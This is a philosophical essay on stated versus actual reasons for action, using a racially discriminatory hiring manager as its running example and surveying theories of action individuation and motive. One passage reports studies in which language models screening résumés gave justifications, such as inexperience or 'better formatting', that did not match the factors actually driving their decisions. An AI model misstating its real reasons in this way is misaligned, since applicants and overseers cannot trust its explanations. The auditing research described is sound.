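# Judging actions by the reasons given for them when the real reasons differ

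## What does it mean for a stated reason to differ from the actual one?

The reason a person gives for an action is not always the reason they acted on. Employers, governments and friends all give justifications that omit, hide or honestly misstate their actual reasons, and computer systems that explain their own decisions can produce the same mismatch. Moral philosophers ask how to judge such actions, and philosophers of action ask whether the reason is part of the action at all. Psychologists study how well people can report their reasons, and courts must decide what to do with a justification they do not believe.

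Suppose a manager reads a job application from a Black woman who meets every advertised requirement. He rejects her because she is Black, but on the form he writes "not enough experience".

The word "reason" could refer to several different things in this story. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. The firm has one post and six good applicants, which is a normative reason to turn five of them away, though not to turn away this one in particular. The actual reason is the consideration the agent acted on, in this case that the applicant is Black. (Philosophers usually call it the "motivating reason", and they disagree over whether it is a fact or a state of the agent's mind.) An explanatory reason is anything that explains why the action happened, including causes the agent never considered, such as the manager's upbringing. The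 stated reason is the one the agent offers as a justification, to others or to himself, such as "not enough experience".

Actual and explanatory reasons are easy to confuse because knowing someone's actual reason usually explains the action too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates them with the example of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona after Iago persuades him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so there is no infidelity to count in favour of killing her, even if infidelity ever could. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, but his belief in it explains the killing. When he deliberates, he thinks about what Desdemona has supposedly done and hardly at all about his own beliefs. His jealousy also explains the killing, but he does not weigh it as a reason to kill her.

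Jealousy is a motive, meaning a desire, aim or feeling that explains why an agent pursued a particular end. An intention is what the agent aims to do or bring about. Some legal theorists say that intention is the "what" of an action and motive the "why", while others treat a motive as a further intention behind the immediate one. In *The Unity of Motive*, Güver (2024) applies both views to the English case of Inglis, in which a mother injected her brain-injured son with a lethal dose of heroin. She intended to kill him, and her motive was to end what she took to be his suffering. The court held her liable for murder because she intended to kill him. Güver observes that, by the court's reasoning, her motive would have mattered just as little if she had wanted to be rid of her least favourite child.

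The hiring manager intends to keep this applicant out of the job. His motive could be contempt, or it could be fear of losing clients who prefer to deal with white staff. Either way, her race is part of his actual reason.

An act-token is a particular action at a particular time, such as this manager's rejecting this applicant on a Tuesday in March. An act-type is a kind of action that many tokens can share, such as rejecting an applicant, filling in a form, or discriminating by race. Individuation is the rule for deciding whether we have one action or two, and whether two actions are of the same type. Did the manager do one thing on Tuesday, or did he do two, rejecting an applicant and discriminating? If a colleague turns away someone who really is short of experience, have the two of them done the same kind of thing? Theories of individuation disagree over whether the reason for an action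 affects the answer.

The phrase "the reasons given" is also ambiguous. It can mean the reasons the agent states or the reasons the facts provide, called normative reasons, which exist whether or not the agent notices them. Suppose the law requires a licence for the job, the applicant's licence lapsed last month, and the manager never checked. The lapsed licence is a good reason to reject her, but the manager neither stated it nor acted on it.

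A stated reason can also be a good reason for an action without being the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical corrupt Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks because the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she tells Parliament that the tax will reduce child obesity, and it will, she has stated a good reason for the tax, but not the one she acted on.

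### How a statement can diverge from the actual reason

Someone who states a reason for acting usually claims both that something is so and that they acted on it. Either claim can be false while the other is true. In an example from Alvarez's *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'* (2008), Albert says that he went to the library because he needed to borrow a book, when he went because Helen, on whom he has a crush, was there. He may well have needed the book, even though that isn't why he went. Alvarez attributes such gaps to either dissimulation or self-deception.

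The manager may also lie in his note. He knows that the applicant has ample experience, but he writes the opposite so that nobody will ask about race. The note is then a pretext, a stated reason offered to hide the actual one. A pretext can also be true. Suppose that everyone on the shortlist has a few more years in the trade than the applicant, and that the manager does not care. He writes "less experience than the shortlisted candidates", which is true but selective, and lets the reader draw the wrong conclusion.

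A person who sincerely rationalizes believes the reason they give and doesn't mean to deceive anyone else. For example, a manager might turn against an applicant as soon as he sees her photograph, then search her file for an objection. He settles on her lack of experience, and from then on believes that was why he rejected her.

A person's stated reason can be his actual reason even when bias produced the belief behind it. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, describes Frank, who hires Arno over Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster and that they are otherwise equal. Maureen in fact types at least as fast, and Frank's belief came from a gender bias he hadn't noticed. Sandis holds that Frank still acted on the consideration of typing speed, so he is right about his reason, and that the bias explains why he was mistaken about Maureen's speed. Similarly, the manager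 in the hiring case might judge an applicant's five solid years of experience to be thin because she is Black, and then reject her for thin experience. His stated reason is his actual reason, and her race is an explanatory reason he never considered. He looks almost the same from outside as the rationalizer, but his belief about her experience came before the decision and contributed to it.

Eslami (2024), in *Knowing One's Own Motivating Reasons*, would be less ready to accept a self-report like Frank's, arguing that people can be sincerely mistaken about the actual reason itself as well as about its background. For example, someone rebukes a friend for a racist remark and thinks the remark was his reason, while onlookers can tell that he is reacting to who made it. Eslami also argues that racists must have racist motivating reasons, even though they cannot always observe or report them,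 because we blame racists for acting as they do and would not blame them in the same way if a poison had caused the behaviour. This argument is less convincing than the example of the friend because it infers the reason from the blame, and a critic who already blames Frank for forming a biased belief does not need a second, hidden reason to explain that blame.

People often act for more than one reason. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a government that taxes sugary drinks partly because some of its members own shares in a low-sugar drinks company. In the mixed version of the hiring case, the manager rejects the applicant because of both limited experience and race. The manager would have overlooked either one alone, but writes down only the experience.

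A person can also have two reasons and act on only one. I may know that vacuuming at dawn will save time later and will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and do it purely to annoy the neighbour. Suppose now that the firm never interviews anyone with less than three years' experience, and that the applicant has two. The manager would have rejected her for that, but he saw the photograph first, rejected her because she is Black, and checked her work history only when he filled in the form. The reason he wrote down is true and would have been enough for him to reject her, but it played no part in his decision.

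Last, a language model can replace the manager. A company has the model read the applications, decide who gets an interview and write a one-line explanation. It rejects the applicant with the explanation "not enough experience", but it would have accepted the same résumé under a white-sounding name.

In tests, language models have given reasons that seem to differ from the actual ones. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen team, a résumé for a mid-level IT job that did not require a second language. The model rejected the candidate, citing a lack of direct IT experience. It approved her and praised her broad experience when the résumé also listed fluent Spanish and some translation work. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes models that sometimes acknowledged that two candidates were equally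 qualified, then chose one for "better formatting" even though the résumés were formatted similarly.

The invented case runs in the opposite direction to the recent evidence. In hiring, lending and university admissions, every race effect that Arcuschin and colleagues detected and the models did not mention favoured the minority-associated group. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, likewise report a gap of about three percentage points in favour of Black candidates for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest such gap among the models they compared. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

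### Operative factors

It is an open question whether a language model acts for reasons, so "actual reason" is an awkward term when applied to a model. But for both the model and the manager, we can ask what would have changed the outcome. An operative factor is an input or internal state that, had it been different, would have changed what the agent or system did.

The idea of an operative factor is broader than that of an actual reason. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful and his concern for his reputation are both operative factors, because he would not have killed her if he had lacked either. A bad mood can be one too. Sandis applies a similar test to reported reasons, counting one as idle only if the person would have done the same thing no matter what he took his reason to be.

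For the hiring case, the test means changing one thing about the applicant and leaving the rest alone.

| Version of the case | Same file, but she is white | Same applicant, with more experience |
|---|---|---|
| The manager lies | Interview | Rejection |
| His note is true but selective | Interview | Rejection |
| He rationalizes afterwards | Interview | Rejection |
| Bias makes him read her experience as thin | Interview | Interview, if he registers the difference |
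| Mixed reasons, neither enough alone | Interview | Interview |
| Experience would have sufficed but played no part | Rejection | Rejection |
| The screening system decides | Interview | Rejection |

The test gives the same result for a liar and a rationalizer because it depends on what led to the decision, not on whether the person who explained the decision was being honest.

The definition has a more serious problem when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose the applicant falls short of the firm's minimum experience and the manager also rejects Black applicants. He would still reject her for the shortfall if her race were different, and for her race if she had enough experience. By the definition, neither is an operative factor, although something plainly produced the rejection. The definition also can't distinguish a manager who acted on both grounds from one who acted on race alone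 and found the shortfall later.

One can try to repair the test by first removing the shortfall in her experience and then varying her race. The decision now flips, which shows that race was enough to get her rejected. But the decision also flips if one first removes the racial difference and then varies her experience. The repaired test shows what could have produced the rejection, but not what did. Finding that out requires evidence about the process, such as whether the manager had opened her work history before he made up his mind. The philosopher Donald Davidson built an influential argument on cases where people have two reasons and act on only one. He held in 1963 that the reason they act on is the one that causes the action. If he is right, there is a fact about which reason moved the manager, but asking what would have happened otherwise does not reveal it.

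Auditors of screening systems apply the counterfactual test to large numbers of applications. Gao and colleagues built pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, turned off each model's randomness, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. This design can identify only operative factors, because one-word answers include no stated reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues compare the decision with the model's written reasoning. They count a factor as an "unverbalized bias" if it flips decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other across many pairs, and the model cites it as a justification in no more than 30 per cent of the flipped cases.

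When an audit compares decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in race, pairs with the same decision don't count because they give no evidence that race had an influence. If a system would reject an applicant for her race and also for her lack of experience, changing her race alone would not change the decision, so her pair doesn't count. The audit can therefore show that race affects the system's decisions in general and still leave open whether it affected the decision about her.

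## Is the reason for an action part of what was done?

We can describe the hiring manager's action as rejecting an applicant, which makes his reason a further fact about him, or as discriminating against her, in which case a full description of the action has to mention her race. Theories of how to individuate actions should help us choose between these descriptions, and philosophers usually test those theories on an example with nothing moral at stake.

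Davidson describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, the man also alerts a prowler that he is home. Maher (2011), in *Action individuation*, calls the man Donald and adds the movement of his hand, which makes five descriptions of what he did. How many actions did he perform?

### One light switch, five descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe and Davidson would say that Donald performed one action, which all five phrases describe. This is the coarse-grained theory. Donald moved his hand, and the light, the bright room and the alarmed prowler were effects of that movement. Each effect gives us a new way to describe the movement, but Donald does nothing more after flipping the switch.

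*How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?* (Ulatowski, 2008) sets out Davidson's condition for identity, which is that events *x* and *y* are the same event if and only if they have exactly the same causes and effects. The condition is hard to apply because those causes and effects are events too, so we would need to know which of them are identical. Davidson later identified events by their place and time instead.

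Davidson held that an agent's reason causes the action. A cause is distinct from its effect, so on his theory the reason can't be part of the action.

His main argument for treating actions as events comes from grammar. If Plum shot White with a gun, it follows that Plum shot White. Davidson explained this by reading the longer sentence as a claim that some event *x* had two features:

∃*x* (Shooting(Plum, White, *x*) & With(a gun, *x*))

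Deleting "with a gun" from "Plum shot White with a gun" leaves "Plum shot White". This is a good reason to think that the shooting and the shooting with a gun were one event. It gives much less support to the claim that Plum's moving his finger was his killing White, since we cannot turn "Plum moved his finger" into "Plum killed White", or the reverse, by deleting a phrase.

If Donald performed only one action, it is unclear whether that action was intentional, because he flipped the switch on purpose but had no idea about the prowler. Anscombe and Davidson reply that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps poisoned water to a house because he wants to kill the people inside. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, his pumping also frightens a squirrel. His action is intentional under the descriptions "pumping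 water" and "poisoning the household", but not under "frightening a squirrel". A hired man who knew nothing about the poison could make the same movements with the same results, but he would not poison the household intentionally. The agent's purpose therefore affects which descriptions his action is intentional under, but it does not change the number of actions.

The phrase "under a description" can be complicated to apply. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article discusses Davidson's case of someone who intentionally causes himself to trip. The description "caused himself to trip" requires both the deliberate movement and the fall that followed, but the fall was involuntary and presumably not intentional under any description.

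The best-known objection to the coarse-grained theory concerns the time of a killing. Smith shoots Jones in January, and Jones dies of the wound in July. If the shooting was the killing, Smith killed Jones six months before Jones died. Anscombe answered that this is odd but true, just as it is odd but true to say that a man married his widow, although she was not a widow at the wedding. This seems a good answer, because the shooting happened in January but could not be described as a killing until Jones died in July.

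A related objection about causes is harder to answer. Donald's moving his hand caused the room to light up. If moving his hand was the same action as alerting the prowler, then his alerting the prowler caused the room to light up, which seems backwards. The word "by" raises the same difficulty. Donald alerted the prowler by flipping the switch, but he did not flip the switch by alerting the prowler, whereas identity holds in both directions. Defenders can reply that describing the same action differently may change whether such sentences are true. That is believable for "by", which we use to explain how someone did something, but less believable for "caused" because, as Ulatowski objects, causation would then depend on our choice of words.

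Alvin Goldman avoided these problems by concluding that Donald performed five actions. On his fine-grained theory, a particular action is an agent's exemplifying a property at a time, and two actions are identical if and only if the agent, the property and the time are the same. Moving one's hand and flipping a switch are different properties, so exemplifying one is a different action from exemplifying the other.

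Goldman did not leave the five actions unconnected. They stand in an order that we express with the word "by", and he called the relation between them level generation. He described four ways in which one act can generate another:

- **Causal.** Flipping the switch generates turning on the light, because the flipping makes the light go on.
- **Conventional.** A train conductor's holding out his arm generates a signal to slow down, because a rule makes the gesture count as one.
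- **Simple.** A politician who calls a war a mistake contradicts himself if he once supported it, and no special rule is needed.
- **Augmentation.** Running 100 metres generates running 100 metres swiftly, if the runner is quick.

Goldman's theory does count the manager's reason as part of what he did. "Rejecting an applicant" and "rejecting an applicant because she is Black" pick out different properties, so the manager performed an action of each kind. But if he was wearing a blue tie, he also performed the action of rejecting an applicant while wearing a blue tie. The theory includes the reason only because it includes every other detail of how he acted, and it gives no ground for treating the reason as more important than the tie.

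The main objection to Goldman's view is that it counts too many actions. On this view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has performed a pumping, a pumping at noon and a pumping while smiling, all distinct. If his pumping occurred at noon, we would normally infer that it was the pumping at noon, but Goldman has to reject that inference. Anscombe compared this way of counting to treating the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two men, when both are Dickens.

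Judith Jarvis Thomson, Irving Thalberg and Carl Ginet took a middle position. On their part-whole theories, an action can include some of its effects as parts. Donald's alerting the prowler includes the prowler's becoming alert, but his moving his hand does not, so these are two actions, and the second is part of the first. His moving his hand and his moving it swiftly are a single action, because "swiftly" describes the movement without adding a part.

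Ginet's version has the most detailed identity condition. Two descriptions refer to one action only if the agent is the same and the times overlap suitably. One of three further conditions must also hold: the descriptions are necessarily equivalent, one action consists in the other (as dialling a number consists in turning the dial several times), or one description merely adds detail about the action's own character. Maher complains that such conditions look ad hoc, as though Ginet designed them only to avoid the other theories' problems.

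If Jones's death is part of Smith's killing him, the killing isn't over until July. So if Smith dies in April, his action continues for three months after his own death. Ulatowski raises this case against Goldman, but it seems at least as much of a problem for anyone who thinks the death is literally part of what Smith did.

### Does the number of actions settle the moral question?

Ginet thought that no other significant question in the philosophy of action depended on how we count actions. He seems to be right about blame.

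In the manager's case, a coarse-grained theorist finds one action, which was both a rejection and an act of racial discrimination. She can condemn it as discrimination without condemning every rejection, just as she can call the pumping intentional as a poisoning but unintentional as a scaring of squirrels. A fine-grained theorist finds at least two actions and can condemn only the discriminating, but she must then explain why that action matters and the one with the blue tie does not, and why the manager doesn't deserve a separate penalty for each thing he did by ticking a box. Both theorists need a moral principle that singles out the applicant's race, and they can't get one by counting actions.

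Hornsby, in *Anomalousness*, removes some of the puzzle by distinguishing an action from the things a person does in performing it. When Mary turns on the light by flipping a switch, she performs one action, but flipping the switch and turning on the light are two things she does. Similarly, the manager performed one action, but rejecting an applicant and discriminating are two things he did. The important question is then which of these things we should judge.

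Ulatowski thinks the number of actions matters more than this, and gives the doctrine of double effect as an example. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to aim at the same harm. Anyone who applies it must separate what the agent intended from what he merely foresaw. Fine-grained and coarse-grained theorists can both do this. A fine-grained theorist can point to two actions, and a coarse-grained theorist can say that the man at the pump intended his action as a pumping and foresaw that it would also be a poisoning.

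Perhaps ordinary people have a settled way of counting actions that philosophers should respect. Ulatowski tested this by randomly assigning 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes at Weber State University to read one of two stories. In both, Smith's job is to pump water into the cistern of a house. Jones tells him that someone has found a way to put a slow-acting substance into the water supply. The substance is a deadly poison in one story and an antibiotic that will cure the occupants of severe infections in the other. Smith replies that he doesn't care and only wants to earn his pay. The occupants drink the water and die in the first story, while in the second they are saved.

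Ulatowski asked the students whether Smith's operating the pump was "the same thing" as his poisoning the occupants or, in the other version, saving them. Of those who read about the poison, 61 per cent said it was, while 87 per cent of those who read about the antibiotic said the two were distinct. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance (χ² = 17.6, p < .001).

Ulatowski suggests that people may be attending to the agent's reasons when they count actions. His own design is evidence against this, because Smith wants his pay in both stories and the stories differ in whether the occupants live. If a good or bad outcome already influences how people count, we can't use their counts as a neutral starting point for a moral verdict.

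Some students may also have answered "distinct" because "saving" people suggests trying to help them, and they did not think Smith had saved anyone. Ulatowski describes a follow-up about a councillor whose secret vote later offends or excites the citizens. Average agreement that he offended them at the moment he voted was 5.0, and average agreement that he excited them then was 2.75. Ulatowski calls these data preliminary. They are also flawed, because the councillor votes against the proposal in the story with the excited citizens, but the statement put to the students, as printed, has him voting for it. In a later article, Ulatowski (2012) again concludes that no single theory of counting fits people's judgments across cases. The evidence supports little more than caution about claims to speak for common sense.

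The theories so far distinguish actions by their times, places, causes and effects. Maher thinks these are the wrong features. He proposes to distinguish actions by their normative function, meaning what entitles someone to perform an action and what the action then permits or requires. His model is a hit in baseball. Only the batter whose turn it is can make a hit, so a fan who runs onto the field and strikes the ball has not made one. Once a batter has made a hit, he may and should run to first base, and the other team should try to get him out.

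Maher extends this to actions outside games. When Elizabeth lifts her arm from her lap, others may ask her why, and she owes them an answer, even if it is only that she felt like it. Her state of mind also helps determine the function of what she does. We can tell someone who left a stove on by accident to be more careful, but if they left it on intentionally, we should ask them what the point was. Maher concludes that an agent's state of mind can be part of what makes an action what it is.

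Maher's theory gives the manager's reason a much better claim to being part of what he did than Goldman's theory does. Rejecting someone for her race exposes him to complaints that rejecting her for inexperience would not, and his blue tie makes no such difference. But we can't use Maher's theory to find out what the manager is answerable for, because we need to know that already to say which action he performed. Maher also doesn't try to say which function each action has. He leaves open whether hitting the pitch and hitting the ball are one action or two, so we can't yet use his theory to count Donald's actions.

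### Building the reason into what we judge

Some philosophers treat the agent's purpose as part of the action. In Ulatowski's account of Georg Henrik von Wright's theory, what someone has done depends on what he intended. Oedipus killed a traveller on the road and married Jocasta, and he intended both. He did not know that they were his father and mother, so on this theory killing his father and marrying his mother were not actions of his. This goes too far, because Oedipus did kill his father, though he did not mean to, and we need to be able to say so before we can excuse him.

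Moral philosophers can count the reason as part of what was done without denying such facts. They need only claim that we should judge more than the bodily movement and its results.

Immanuel Kant judges the maxim, the "subjective principle of action" on which someone acts. In one of his examples, a man whose maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means is holding a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it. To decide whether the man may keep the money, Kant asks whether he could act on his maxim and at the same time will that it become a universal law. A maxim like this includes an aim, so two people who keep identical deposits could be acting on different maxims.

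The man has to decide which description of his conduct to test. If his maxim names this deposit, this dead owner and today's date, he can universalize it easily, because hardly anyone else will ever be in a position to follow it. Birondo (2007), in *Kantian Reasons for Reasons*, defends Onora O'Neill's solution, which is to identify the maxim with the underlying intention and test that. When I make coffee for a new visitor, for example, I have many specific intentions about the water and the mug, but they all serve my underlying intention to make the visitor feel welcome.

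O'Neill's solution rules out maxims that are too specific, but it doesn't specify how general a maxim should be. The manager might be trying to keep Black people out of the firm, to hire staff whom the clients will like, or simply to make money. All three could be true of him, and the last two sound harmless. To find out what guides him, we could ask what he would do if these aims conflicted. If he would reject Black applicants even when doing so lost him clients, he has a maxim of exclusion, not just one of pleasing clients. We can't learn this by finding the most flattering principle that fits his conduct.

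Some interpreters treat a maxim as the agent's reason for acting. Birondo disagrees and calls maxims "reasons for reasons", because they explain why a person acts on certain facts. On his account, if a manager rejects an applicant because of her race, his maxim explains why he acts on that fact. O'Neill holds that people can be unaware of their maxims. The manager may sincerely report that he turns away inexperienced applicants, a principle that would easily pass Kant's test, but his report does not show that this was his maxim.

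In 1930, W. D. Ross used "act" for the thing done and "action" for the doing of it from a certain motive. On his view, acts are right or wrong, and actions are morally good or bad. If a swimmer rescues a child only for the reward, the rescue is the right act, but the action has no moral goodness. Ross held that we can't be obliged to act from a particular motive, because we can't choose our motives at will. A coarse-grained theorist, who counts the rescue as one event, could accept his distinction, because Ross judges the same rescue once without its motive and once with it.

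Christine Korsgaard treats the reason for an action as part of what was done. *Acting for a Reason* (2008) argues that for both Aristotle and Kant, what we choose, and what has moral value, is an act done for the sake of an end. *Actuar por una razón* (2017), a Spanish version of the essay, discusses Jack, who goes to Chicago because his mother needs his help. On Korsgaard's view, Jack chooses to go there in order to help his mother, rather than choosing to go and then happening to have a motive. By choosing this, he endorses the act as suited to that end. If he went to escape his creditors, he would buy the same ticket, but he would have chosen something else, with a different moral value.

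The difference between Ross and Korsgaard matters when someone acts badly for a reason he hides. Ross could ask whether it was right to turn the applicant away and judge the manager's contempt separately. For Korsgaard, judging the rejection without its end would miss what has moral value.

Robert Audi keeps Ross's separation of deed from motive and adds a third element, the manner in which people act. In *Manners of Action*, a chapter of his book *Of Moral Conduct*, Audi (2023) argues that philosophers have neglected manner, although it can be right or wrong and people can intend it. He treats conduct in the book as a combination of deed, motive and manner. In his view, obligations are to do certain types of deed, and the motive determines how much credit someone deserves for a particular deed.

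But a word such as "revenge" seems to name a deed and a motive at once. Audi separates them by asking what the person was trying to control. Someone who takes revenge directs his behaviour towards harming another person, and that end makes the behaviour an intentional action. Why he wants to harm the person is a further question, and the answer to it is his motive. On this test, the manager's deed is keeping the applicant out of the job, and his hostility to Black people is his motive. (Racial discrimination is also the obvious challenge to the rest of Audi's scheme, since employers seem to have an obligation not to act on that motive.)

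The boundary between a deed and the reason for it is clear only after we have decided which aim to consider, and people often have several at once. Anscombe's man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household. She allows that we may speak of four intentions here, or of one. The poisoning belongs to his reason if we take his deed to be filling the cistern, but if we take the poisoning itself as his deed, his motive is whatever he has against the household. Similarly, if the manager is aiming for an all-white staff, and not just to reject this one person, then race is part of his deed rather than his motive.

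Manner is even harder to separate from the deed. A reviewer of Audi's book points out that his test for motives can't work for manner, because the manner may be part of the end. For example, a nurse may want to help a patient gently, and the gentleness may be the whole point. Some English verbs, such as "berate" and "soothe", already include a manner. The reviewer concludes that adding a manner just makes the type of act more specific, and that no privileged line separates what someone does from how they do it.

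Audi would answer that manner belongs to the particular action, whereas a type of act is a property of the person. The reviewer's counterexample is a party guest who turns away from Cedric to greet Delia. Her single movement is abrupt as a way of ignoring Cedric and eager as a way of greeting Delia. Calling the movement itself both abrupt and eager would misleadingly suggest that it had both qualities in the same respect. The example is persuasive, but it does not undermine Audi's moral point, because a manager who rejects someone contemptuously may wrong her by his manner whether or not we count the contempt as part of the deed.

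None of these philosophers counts the agent's stated reason as part of what was done. Kant tests the maxim a person acts on, Ross considers the motive they act from, and Korsgaard considers the end for which they choose the act. Audi looks at the end they are trying to achieve and their reason for pursuing it. Anscombe comes closest to giving the agent's words a role, because she identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and we normally ask the agent that question. But the man at the pump still intended to poison the household, even if he lies and says he only wanted to fill the cistern.

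The manager also misled whoever would read the form. His stated reason is part of that action, and he had a reason for misleading them too.

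## What does an externalist "because" clause say about an action?

In one version of the hiring case, the firm interviews nobody with less than three years' experience. The applicant has two, but the manager rejects her for her race before he looks at her work history. When he fills in the form, he knows that she is inexperienced, so he has a reason for rejecting her that would satisfy his employer. He still did not reject her because she was inexperienced. For that to be true, it is not enough that he had this reason and rejected her, and philosophers of action disagree about what else is required.

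### Davidson's challenge

Before Davidson's 1963 paper, some philosophers thought that explaining an action differed in kind from explaining an event such as an engine failure. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, illustrates the idea with Erin, who leaves a room because the meeting is over. On this view, to ask why she left is to ask what counted in favour of leaving from her point of view. The answer makes sense of her leaving without explaining how it came about. Davidson pointed out that a consideration can make sense of an action and play no part in it. For example, Erin might also have had a bus to catch but forgotten about it.

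Davidson answered that the reason someone acts on is a pair of attitudes that cause the action: a "pro attitude", such as a desire, towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The manager wants to keep Black people out of the firm and believes that rejecting this applicant will help. If that pair caused the rejection, it was his reason. He may also want experienced staff and believe that rejecting her will serve that aim, but this second pair did not cause the rejection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view is that explanations that cite a person's reasons are in some way causal.

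Davidson himself found a difficulty, which he illustrated with a climber who wants to be safer and believes that loosening his hold on a rope would make him so. The desire and belief unnerve him so badly that his grip loosens. They cause the movement they would have justified, yet he does not let go for a reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this kind of route from attitude to movement a deviant causal chain. Suppose, similarly, that the manager wants the applicant gone and notices her form lying beside the shredder, and the temptation makes his hand shake so much that he knocks it in. She loses her chance because of what he wanted and believed, but he hasn't rejected her.

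An obvious repair is to require that the attitudes cause the action in the right way. Davidson suggested that the right way goes through practical reasoning, but he despaired of spelling it out. Hieronymi suspects that complexity wasn't his only reason for despairing, because he later wrote that any such account would need notions beyond those he began with, such as that of a good reason. She also cites Jason Dickenson, who argues that the theory fails Davidson's own test because it can't explain why someone who recognizes two reasons acts on only one.

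Hieronymi's own, deliberately modest proposal is that someone who acts for a reason takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, thereby forms an intention, and carries it out. She leaves open whether the settling is a causal process. Her proposal fits the manager well, since the photograph settled the question for him and the work history came too late to do so.

### Stout's externalism

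Rowland Stout agrees with Davidson that reasons explain actions causally, but disagrees about what the reasons are. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, Stout (1991) gives the example "Boris returned the jacket because he could not afford it," where the "because" clause is about Boris's finances. Many philosophers would say that the more immediate explanation is that Boris *thought* he could not afford the jacket, and that his finances matter only because they led him to think so. Stout calls this the "internalist shift" and rejects it. On his view, an externalist "because" clause explains an action by citing a fact in the world that justifies it, without relying on a more basic explanation about the agent's mind.

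The word "externalism" has other uses in philosophy. Williams's "external reasons" are reasons a person would have whatever he cared about. The dispute over them is about which reasons people have, whereas Stout asks what explains their actions. Externalism about mental content is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Someone could accept that view and still hold that only thoughts explain actions.

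Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, begins with what justifies an action. If a lecturer concludes that she should send a dossier to the examinations committee because a student has plagiarized an essay, she infers this from the plagiarism. She could not infer it from her mental state, because a state of believing, like a mountain, is not something one can draw a conclusion from. The *fact* that she believes it is the right sort of thing to draw a conclusion from, but it is usually the wrong fact, since people seldom need to consult their own psychology to decide what to do. Dancy describes an exception, in which a climber avoids a cliff because he believes it is crumbling and knows that this belief will make him nervous and more likely to fall.

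Stout then compares two rules that might govern a football referee:

- **Rule 1.** Blow the final whistle if and only if you believe that 90 minutes of non-injury time have passed.
- **Rule 2.** Blow the final whistle if and only if 90 minutes of non-injury time have passed.

A referee who blows the whistle after 85 minutes, wrongly believing that 90 have passed, has made a mistake. He would not have made one if the right rule were Rule 1, to blow the whistle when he believes 90 minutes have passed. The right rule must therefore be Rule 2, to blow it when 90 minutes have passed, so the time that has passed, rather than his belief about it, justifies blowing the whistle.

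Many philosophers would accept this and still say that only beliefs and desires cause actions. Michael Smith, for example, holds that normative reasons are truths but the reasons that motivate us are psychological states. Stout objects that this splits action into two stages. First, the agent responds rationally to the facts by forming beliefs and intentions. Then these attitudes cause his body to move, and the facts that justify the movement have no further role. In Stout's words, "Reason has done its work before action gets started." He finds this unacceptable because the agent does something to the world only in the second stage.

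Dancy asks whether a justifying fact, such as the fact that one person owes another a favour, could cause a body to move, and expects the answer "no". Stout agrees that the debt doesn't move the agent's body. The agent does that himself, but the debt can be part of the causal explanation of why he moved it as he did. Stout compares the debt to the distance between two objects that attract each other. The distance doesn't pull them together, but we need it to explain the strength of gravity's pull.

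The referee who blows at 85 minutes is a harder case for Stout, because there is no fact that 90 minutes have passed to explain what he did. Stout's solution starts with a way of justifying decisions that includes Rule 2 and builds in the assumption that 90 minutes have passed. This narrower way of justifying supports blowing the whistle whatever the clock shows. It is a bad one, because the assumption is false, but it is the one that caused the referee's action. To say that he believed 90 minutes had passed is to say that the way of justifying that caused his action included that assumption. The belief describes how the process worked and was not one of the considerations fed into it.

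Stout (2007), in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, applies this idea to deviant chains. If the wind blows a window open and the window hits the button of a tumble dryer, the wind has caused the washing to become dry but hasn't dried it. The drying belongs to the dryer's way of working. Similarly, on Stout's account, someone brings about a result intentionally if and only if the result belongs to the working of a mechanism that they embody, and that mechanism characteristically produces whatever should happen, according to some version of practical rationality, to bring about the result. A version of practical rationality is a way of arriving at recommendations for action. It can include unjustified goals and false assumptions, as when someone goes to the kitchen for a banana that isn't there, but it must also respond to the way things are.

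The climber's grip does not loosen through a mechanism like this. If his fingers had been strapped to the rope, a climber who was trying to let go would have undone the straps, while an unnerved one would only have trembled. Stout admits that he has not yet explained what it is for a result to "belong" to a process, and without that explanation we can't be sure that a new deviant case won't refute the theory.

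The title of Stout's book, *Things that happen because they should* (1996), summarises the theory. Rachlin's review of it, *Philosophical behaviorism*, welcomes its treatment of belief and desire, which behaviourist psychologists had avoided as unobservable events inside the organism. Stout had already argued in 1991 that what someone intends depends on how they would behave in an indefinite number of hypothetical situations. If so, what the manager says is one more piece of his behaviour, and we have to weigh it against what he would do with other applicants.

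### When the agent is wrong about the facts

Cases of error provide the best argument for the internalist shift. Stout (2009), in *Was Sally's reason for running from the bear that she thought it was chasing her?*, sets it out for Sally, who runs because she thinks a bear is after her:

1. When there is no bear, Sally's reason for running is not that a bear is chasing her.
2. So, in that case, her reason can only be that she believes a bear is chasing her.
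3. Whether her belief is true or false makes no difference to her reasons.
4. So, even when there is a bear, her reason is only that she believes a bear is chasing her.

Jonathan Dancy rejects the first step. He holds that the reason someone acts on must be the kind of thing that could count in favour of the action, and Sally's belief normally isn't. So he takes her reason to be that a bear is chasing her, even if there is no bear. He accepts that a false consideration can then explain what someone did. We can say that the referee blew the whistle because 90 minutes had passed, *as he believed*, without implying that they had. Dancy can allow this because he doesn't think such explanations are causal.

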